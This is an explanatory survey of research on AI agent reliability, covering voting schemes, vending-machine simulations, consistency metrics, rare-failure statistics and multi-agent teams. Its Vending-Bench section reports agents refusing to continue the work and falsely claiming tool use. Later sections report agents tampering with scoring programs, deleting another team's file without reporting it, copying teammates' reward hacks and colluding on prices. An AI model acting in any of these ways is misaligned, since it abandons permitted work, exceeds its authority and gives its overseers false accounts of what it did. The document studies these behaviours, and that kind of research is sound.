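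If errors are independent and occur at a rate of one in 1,000, requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle, while single calls would have essentially no chance. The actual run made every move correctly, using more than 3.1 million calls. The researchers estimated that choosing a cheap model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

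One move took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model read one list from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. If most replies had contained this mistake, the wrong move would have won the vote, and that one error would have made the whole solution invalid.

The method worked because the puzzle has several convenient properties. Someone had already divided it into steps and supplied a strategy that gives one correct move at each step. Each call needs only the current position of the disks, correct answers are identical, and no move takes effect until the vote is over. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could print the same moves at almost no cost, but they wanted to test a way of making models reliable.

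Closing a company's books has few of these properties. The right next step may depend on something an agent finds in an old email. Meyerson and colleagues began testing harder cases by having agents propose ways to split up a multiplication and vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has exact answers, so this result doesn't show that agents could divide up office work in the same way.

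### When most of the votes are wrong

The method fails on a much shorter puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked models for one move at a time in Checkers Jumping, where two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. When OpenAI's o4-mini made every move in a separate call, it failed on puzzles with n above 11, which take more than 143 moves.

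The model made almost no errors on most of the moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Extra votes on such a move only make the wrong answer more likely to win. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, had the same problem at n = 15. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low on every move, which is why voting works so well there. An average error rate would not distinguish the two puzzles, so anyone using this method has to look for the hardest steps.

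Separate calls also take away the model's chance to notice a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé therefore restored a little context. Their system first takes several votes on the next move and accepts the move if all agree. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current and the previous position, and the system takes its votes from these longer attempts. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves. The system would still accept a mistake if all the first votes agreed on it.

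Different models mostly had difficulty with different moves, so using a second model might also help. GPT-5.2 did better on the longer puzzles when it could make several moves per call than when it made each move in isolation. The best way to split a task may therefore change with each new model, and a harness designed around an older model's weaknesses could limit a newer model's performance.

### Runaway failures in a simulated business

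Running a business tests recovery from mistakes better than solving puzzles, which end at the first wrong move. A business can survive many mistakes if its manager notices them. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email, set prices and told a second agent to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

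Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had some runs that failed, usually after the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. The agents often treated this error as a crisis instead of checking again later, as a person would have.

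In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, then refused to continue on the grounds that the police were now handling the matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that it was using a tool but did not call it.

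A full context window does not explain these failures well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history reached its limit after 51 days on average, but sales stopped after 102. Across nine models, the correlation between these two times was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Self-conditioning is a more natural explanation, because each alarmed message stays in the history and makes another one more likely. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation. To do so, they would have had to replace the alarmed messages with calm ones and resume the run.

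Such a breakdown is hard to detect automatically. Khanal and colleagues flagged runs in which the agent's last five tool calls became unusually varied, and found these "meltdowns" in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. These were two of the best models in the study, and they attributed the meltdowns to the models' more ambitious strategies. The measure itself may be the reason, because an agent crosses the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls, as it might when it searches for a file, reads it, edits it and runs a test. An agent stuck calling one tool repeatedly would never trigger it.

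Newer models seem much less prone to stop trading altogether. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a second version of the benchmark, which lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers and delays. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a competition between three machines in which Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182. The conditions differ too much to compare this amount with the 2025 results, but an agent that abandoned the business in the spring could hardly have earned it. The reported misconduct was that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

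An agent's final balance shows little about what it did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark, therefore also scores how agents run individual sites and how their performance changes over time and with the size of the business. Measurements like these would show whether an agent with a strong average neglected the business for long periods.

### From puzzles to office work

The puzzles are harder than real work in two respects. They forbid tools, such as the spreadsheet an office agent would use to add up a column of numbers. Pushkin and Abbé cite work in which models that failed to write out the solution to a puzzle could write a correct program to solve it. Many of the puzzles also count a run as failed at the first error, whereas a programming agent can fix its code when a test fails.

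In other respects the adding task and the move-by-move puzzles are easier, because they come with a plan, one right answer at each step and all the necessary information. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. It may not even be necessary for an agent with a calculator, though the agent would still have to call the right tool hundreds of times without losing its place.

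Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also affects more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it has a bad plan or lacks the right tool, and readers can't always distinguish these causes from self-conditioning by looking at a trace.

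The method can be applied to other work, but the error rates do not transfer, since a model's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers is a poor guide to how well it matches invoices. An accounts office could copy a past month's books, plant a mistake in the agent's early work in half of the copies, and count how many unrelated entries later go wrong. If the copies with the planted mistake have more wrong entries, the office could repeat the test with a fresh run that starts from corrected figures, to see whether a clean history is worth the effort of checking it.

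## Tests of the same agent across repeated runs and different domains

An accounts office that tries its agent once on a copy of last month's books learns whether the agent can close the books, but not whether it would succeed again. If the agent will run thousands of times, the office also needs to know whether it fails at random or always on the same kind of work. An average score over many tasks doesn't show which, because both kinds of agent can have the same average.

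### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each attempts every task eight times, the first can be expected to succeed in all eight runs on only 43% of tasks (0.9^8), and the second on 90%. Once staff know which tasks the second agent can't do, they can do those themselves and don't need to check the others, whereas they have to check all of the first agent's work because it can fail on any task.

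*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests for a simulated shop and airline, introduced pass^k to capture this difference. It is the chance that all k separate runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Researchers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that works, but an agent handling a customer's refund usually gets only one attempt. The two names are easy to confuse, and Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe pass^k in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* but call it pass@k.

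To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If eight runs out of ten succeed, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain no failure, so pass^3 is 0.47. Every group of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.51, and on average this method overestimates pass^3.

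Repeated runs in τ-bench start from the same request and database. Only the wording of the conversation varies, because language models play both the agent and the customer. Real customers vary more, so an agent could well be less consistent with them.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, still uses the measure. It divides pass^3 by the average success rate, so a score of 1 means the agent always repeats its successes. The first agent above would score 0.81, and the second would score 1.

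### Four dimensions of reliability

Under pass^k, an agent that fails every task scores zero, even though it is perfectly consistent. To measure reliability separately from ability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defined twelve metrics for four dimensions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means that repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user phrases a request differently. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded. Safety refers only to how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

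Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it passes half the time contributes 0.

| Agent with a 90% average | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Always passes 80% of tasks, passes the others half the time | 0.80 | 0.80 |
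| Always passes 90% of tasks, never the others | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The formula can lower an agent's score even as the agent becomes more useful. An agent that improves from 5% to 50% success on a hard task drops from 0.81 to 0 for that task. The score also partly depends on accuracy, since an agent with a 95% average success rate can't score below 0.81 overall. Small samples inflate the score, so with five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

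Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are now behind the leading models. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent ran every task five times, and further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time.

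Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The scoring may partly explain this. Most models already coped well with failing tools and altered formats, so they had little room to improve there, and an agent that goes from never solving a task to sometimes solving it scores lower on outcome consistency. The scoring doesn't explain the agents' sensitivity to rewording, though. Many models that handled a broken tool well still did worse when the same instruction was worded differently.

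Agents were also more consistent from run to run in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Order can matter a great deal in the accounts office. An agent that pays before searching the ledger takes the same actions as one that searches first, but its search comes too late to inform the payment.

Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they stated 80% confidence, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to check. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence on successes than on failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it did not noticeably improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

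Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on the rate of violations multiplied by their average severity. They leave it out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score can also hide one, because a single high-severity violation in 100 tasks counts the same as four low-severity ones. A company should therefore look at severe violations separately.

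The version in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning is the one to use for these results, because an earlier preprint had an error in its calculation of outcome consistency.

### The same agents in other kinds of work

If reliability differs between an airline's help desk and web research, testing an agent in one domain may reveal little about how it performs in another. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot that moves objects. Their benchmark, HORIZON, makes tasks longer in controlled ways. They measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's unnecessary actions didn't make a task count as longer. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes eight actions. They collected more than 3,100 runs by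 agents based on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, all from 2025.

Tasks with the same number of steps were harder in some domains than in others. A robot agent could reliably move a single block but failed completely when a task needed three moves in a row, while web agents could still handle that many steps. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will manage as many steps elsewhere as it does on websites.

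Some comparisons between the domains are less reliable because Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened the tasks in different ways. They mainly lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting extra steps that the agent could not skip, and web and robot tasks by joining separate tasks. As in the batch of 40 invoices, a mistake in one joined task need not damage the next, whereas a mistake in an inserted step can ruin everything after it. A difference between web and database agents could therefore come from the lengthening method.

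The researchers also had a language model sort the failures into seven types, and a run could have more than one. As tasks got longer, bad plans and lapses of memory, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main types. The researchers checked the model's labels against those of human experts on 40 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the experts scored 0.84, while the experts scored only 0.61 with one another. Sorting the failures is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and the share of each type is approximate.

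The same type of failure needs different checks in different domains. One of the seven types is failing to notice that the environment has changed, or that it hasn't. A web agent assumed that a slow page had loaded and acted on the wrong person's profile. An operating-system agent didn't notice that a command had been denied permission and kept issuing commands that depended on it. A database agent kept using column names that had changed, which can produce wrong results without an error message. A harness that stops on error messages might catch the operating-system failure but not the web failure, and would catch the database failure only sometimes.

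Stronger models also fail in different ways from weaker ones. Ritchie and colleagues gave models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. Even the best, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Weaker models often put information in the wrong field, as when GPT-4o entered "high" as a ticket's status instead of its priority. Several mid-strength models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs", found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches. GPT-5 mostly avoided such basic errors but misjudged what people meant. When a customer wrote that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim", GPT-5 treated this as a request to change the name instead of a way to find the account.

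An agent might make the Vortex Labs mistake every time, which would make it highly consistent. A manager could find the mistake with a few tests and fix it by changing the search tool. The misreading of Sarah Kim's message is harder to prevent, because customers can be ambiguous in so many ways. A company that switches to a stronger model may therefore have fewer failures, but its old tests may check for the wrong ones.

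Results on a wider range of paid work have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because these scores are averages, an agent at 41.3% might complete the same two fifths of the projects dependably, or it might have a two-in-five chance on any of them. A client would use the agent very differently in each case.

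### Rare failures in 10,000 runs

A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can produce many failures in deployment. If an agent fails in 0.8% of runs, a company that runs it 10,000 times should expect 80 failures. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 55%.

The 0.8% figure comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

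Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but small differences mean less because the uncertainty in these estimates can be wide. Faisal gives a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

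These projections assume that agents are as likely to cheat on a company's tasks as on the test's. Gray Swan describes the test's tasks as ordinary, but its researchers wrote the 25 scenarios to measure a hazard rather than sampling them at random from agents' everyday work. The score is also an average over scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that one scenario could expect 2,000 cases in 10,000 runs, while other companies might see none.

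Cheating can also make agents look more capable than they are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring on every run, which would give it a high pass^k even if it couldn't do the task.

### What a test without failures can prove

The 299 clean runs needed to show 99% reliability are an example of the rule of three in statistics. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

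Testing for rare failures soon takes an impractical number of runs. To show that an agent makes fewer than one double payment in 10,000 runs, an office needs 30,000 runs without one. If a single run fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation has a target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, a manufacturer would have to fly three billion hours without such an error to prove by testing alone that it meets the target.

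Benchmarks are far too small for this. An agent that passed all five runs of each of the 26 corrected airline tasks would have 130 clean runs, but its failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or 230 failures in 10,000. The rate on new requests could be higher still, because the runs cover only 26 tasks. If these were a random sample of the airline's requests and the agent handled each one perfectly, it could still fail on about 11% of the rest.

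Targeted tests need fewer runs. Suppose the office worries that the agent will pay twice when a reply is lost, and knows from its records that 2% of payments get no reply. If a tester simulates a lost reply 300 times and the agent never pays twice, the failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. If so, lost replies cause double payments in at most 0.02% of all payments, or two in 10,000. Showing the same with random payments would take 15,000 runs without a double payment. But the tester has to think of the situation first and know how often it arises.

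A clean record may no longer hold after the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, so Pan and colleagues advise companies to retest whatever the change affects. A company that adopts a new model every few months may never complete 30,000 runs on one version.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent, but they may cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed how often per mile self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's monthly figures varied about twice as much as independent events would. An analysis that ignored this extra variation seemed to show a slight improvement, but after allowing for it the trend was indistinguishable from no change. Clustering doesn't change the average of 80 cases in 10,000 runs, but all 80 may occur in the same week.

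Agents can cause such clusters themselves when they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and when that cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company whose agents share a record of their work could therefore see far more cheating than was measured in tests of single agents.

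## Experiments on teams of agents

Agents that see each other's work can pass on bad habits, but they can also divide a job and catch each other's mistakes. To find out which effect is larger, researchers give the same tasks to one agent and to a team. A fair comparison is hard because a team usually does more work than a single agent, and extra work can improve the result even if the agents never exchange a message.

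### One agent against four kinds of team

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in teams using the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid layouts. Teams typically had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised layout. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark.

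The table gives the success rate of single agents and the relative change in that rate for two of the layouts.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
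| PlanCraft | Building items in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |

On financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a centralised team, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, which requires planning a sequence of moves, every team layout did worse than a single agent, with losses ranging from 39% for the hybrid layout to 70% for the independent one. Teams did 0.3% worse on average across all benchmarks and layouts, but this average does not predict how they perform on either kind of task.

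The traces suggest why the results differ so much. Research on a company merger splits naturally into separate tasks. One agent read news and regulatory material, another read the company's filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less material.

A crafting task does not split in this way. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe takes one call and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used part of its limited budget on messages about the other two steps.

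The losses on software repair are too small to support a firm conclusion. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, because these tasks are expensive to run. With eight models, each layout had 160 runs on each benchmark, so the centralised team's 3% loss on SWE-bench comes to two or three runs.

It is also unclear whether the experiment equalised computing effort. Kim and colleagues state that every layout had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they allowed a single agent ten cycles of action, a decentralised team 27 and the workers in a centralised team 45. The overheads of 58% to 515% match the extra turns that teams took, with a single agent taking 7.2 turns and a hybrid team 44.3. If the token budgets were equal, a hybrid team had about 108 tokens per turn and a single agent 667, so the team's agents could barely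 reason between messages. If the budgets were unequal, part of the gain on financial analysis may come from extra work. Unequal budgets seem more likely, because single agents achieved five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid teams, with almost the same success rate.

### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues' main finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. They put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, above which extra agents are more likely to do harm. This rule held in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but it fits the results of the whole study less well. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on Workbench, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the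 time.

The statistical evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The threshold is the ratio of two fitted coefficients, and one of them, the direct effect of adding agents, is indistinguishable from zero. Kim and colleagues report that the finding survives a stricter test that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.004). But that p-value is for a coefficient that shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. In the same test, the coefficient for how the benefit of extra agents shrinks has a p-value of 0.105. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

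A simple model still gives a reason to expect a turning point somewhere. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) treats a round of discussion as a chance for each agent to change its answer. Suppose that an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. If 60% of the agents start out right, the round corrects 12% of the team and misleads 6%, so accuracy rises. If 80% start out right, it corrects 6% and misleads 8%, so accuracy falls. The break-even point is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. These probabilities are invented, and real ones depend on the model and the task, so the threshold is unlikely to be the same everywhere.

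Kim and colleagues also tested three models from late 2025 on web research. The best team layout raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. This fits the idea that weaker single agents gain more from teams. But picking the best of four layouts favours the teams, and GPT-5.2's three-point gain on 100 tasks could easily be chance. All three models are well behind those of December 2026.

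Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict the best layout from the features of a task. They report that it identifies the best layout in 87% of cases held back from the fitting. For the three newer models, however, it predicted the hybrid layout every time, and the hybrid layout never came first. The equation's cross-validated R², the share of the variation in results that it explains in data not used to fit it, is 0.373. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues had reported 0.513 for an earlier version with 180 combinations and four benchmarks. An equation that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the study's detailed measurements of coordination add very little to its predictions.

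### What the 17-fold figure measures

The most quoted result of this study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. Google's January announcement described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent teams cannot have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, as many readers will assume, because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks and even doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

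The two figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on an analysis of the tokens in the traces. Kim and colleagues measure the error rate separately, by dividing a team's failure rate by a single agent's, and report a ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams (a 63.0% failure rate, against 53.4% for a single agent) and about 1.01 for centralised teams.

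It is unclear what the larger figures add. Independent agents have the highest score, even though they exchange no messages and so have little coordination that could fail. Once the analysis included the other measurements, the score by itself had no detectable effect on performance.

The independent layout was also an unusually poor kind of team, because it had no comparison or vote to stop a wrong output from going straight into the result. The study supports checking agents' work before combining it, but it does not show that independent agents whose answers go to a vote would do worse than one agent.

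### More agents or more attempts

Many studies of teams do not compare them with voting. If five agents discuss a question and do better than one agent that answers once, the improvement may come from the discussion or simply from having five attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies to separate these explanations. Among the comparisons that also reported a result for repeated sampling, teams beat a single attempt in 123. In 53 of those, the team did no better than several attempts by one model.

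In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A vote on five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the agents then discussed their answers, accuracy fell by about three percentage points to 71.5%, and the discussion added to the cost.

Discussion uses considerably more tokens than voting. In a two-round discussion among five agents, each agent answers twice and reads the other four agents' replies in between. If each reply is as long as the original prompt, the discussion uses as many tokens as 20 separate attempts, four times as many as the vote.

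Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer if all the agents have received the same relevant information and no outside tool supplies more. Discussion may still help, because a model does not extract everything from a prompt on its first attempt and messages may lead it to reconsider. But using the same number of tokens for further attempts may help just as much.

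*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* directly tests whether discussion helps agents more than simply revising their own answers. Small open models answered questions alone and then revised their answers twice. Before revising, they read their teammates' answers in one condition, reread only their own in another, and read answers to unrelated questions in a third. On mathematics problems, the unrelated answers helped about as much as rereading. Rereading alone improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and discussion differed from it by no more than three, so most of the benefit of discussion apparently came from the chance to revise.

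### How many agents add something new

Max Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others pull with them. The scaling law in the study named after him starts from the survey formula for correlated votes, but lets the correlation fall as the team grows. If the correlation in a team of N agents is c/N^β, the team is worth this many independent agents:

N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^β)

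When β is 0, the correlation never falls, and a team of any size is worth at most 1/c independent agents. When β is between 0 and 1, the number of independent agents the team is worth keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. When β is 1 or more, that number grows in proportion to the team.

When Qwen2.5-7B agents discussed the mathematics problems, β was about 0 and c was 0.57, so thirty agents were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. Thirty agents that did not read each other's answers were equivalent to about six independent ones. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty agents that discussed their answers were equivalent to 1.2.

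These numbers measure only how varied the answers are, so thirty agents that all give the right answer would count as one. Individual agents got more answers right after discussion. Low variety is a problem when the team relies on a vote to overrule mistakes, because agents that have talked each other into the same mistake will all vote for it.

The law may still save money on testing. Pilots with at most five agents predicted the results for up to thirty agents with an average error of no more than 12%. Of the changes the study tried, only mixing model families raised the ceiling; letting agents read fewer teammates' answers or discuss for fewer rounds did not. However, in Kim and colleagues' web research tests, centralised teams that combined stronger and weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

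Accuracy can also fall as a team grows. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight agents took turns discussing questions for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the team's answer. Versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not benefit from teammates. Versions with about 70 billion typically improved as the team grew, then got worse. In one test on abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

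Li and colleagues padded the conversations with neutral text so that every team read the same amount, because longer conversations are harder to follow and their length alone might have explained the decline. The algebra scores come from this test, and the inverted U remained.

The evidence for the exact peak is weak. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the rise from 61% to 73% is six more correct answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also claim the pattern only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent, which excludes systems that only get worse. The large drops are more convincing. On a logical reasoning subject, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points when the team grew from one agent to eight.

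In their November 2026 study of web development, Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to 32 and found an optimum near eight, the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent. They used Kimi K2 and eight types of application, from online shops to birthday reminders. This optimum does not measure the quality of the software, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. If one agent uses 8,000 tokens on a job and eight agents use 16,000 in total, the figure per agent falls from 8,000 to 2,000 even though the job uses twice as many tokens.

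No single team size was best across these studies. Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents on an agent benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Very large groups may fail to agree on an answer. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees a small part of a flag and the group has to name the country. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 agents split between two countries.

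### When each agent holds part of the answer

In the flag game, each agent knows something the others do not, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof requires. Teams ought to be most useful in such cases, especially if there is too much material for one agent to read. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can combine their information.

Researchers divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents. The easiest tasks need one short result from each agent, such as the largest number in its share. Harder ones need a chain of exchanges between neighbours, and the hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, may require information from every agent. The researchers tested three open models on each task, with agents communicating by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1,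 16.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent to separate the effect of coordination from the difficulty of the tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, teams of two succeeded 15% to 49% less often than the single agent, and teams of fifty succeeded 80% to 100% less often on the two harder groups of tasks. No model succeeded on the hardest tasks with fifty or more agents, whereas success on the easiest tasks stayed above 40% even with 100.

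Liu and colleagues conclude that agents share enough information but fail to combine it. DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88% partial credit on the easiest tasks but gave exactly the right answer only 62% of the time. This gap offers some support for their conclusion, but partial credit on those tasks measures how close an answer is to the right one, not which facts each agent received. Some of the gap may therefore come from calculation errors. The larger teams also exchanged fewer messages per pair of agents and may never have received some of the facts.

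The scoring is stricter than most offices would need because every agent has to produce the complete answer, whereas an accounts office needs only one correct set of books. The tasks still show what makes a team hard to scale. Reporting one invoice total requires little from other agents, but an agent that needs every other agent's result will struggle as the team grows.

Newer models are better at pooling facts, though only one of those tested came close to matching a single agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other Claude models.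 A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups did worse than chance because they relied on the facts that every agent already knew.

### Stronger models and better organisation

Poor results with older models might be weak evidence of what a well-organised team of current agents can do. Wu and colleagues tested organisation directly, using Brooks's idea of a surgical team, in which a few specialists support one person in charge. In their system, an orchestrator leads agents with fixed roles and limits the direct messages between them.

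This team completed 84% of the required functions in five web applications, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with assigned roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better organisation. The team's lead over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was much smaller, at 85.7% to 82.0%. The two used nearly the same number of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. One entry in the data looks wrong, since it has Claude Code writing 1,070 working lines of code with only 1,174 tokens. With five tasks and a gap of under four points, the safest reading is that the team and Claude Code did about equally well.

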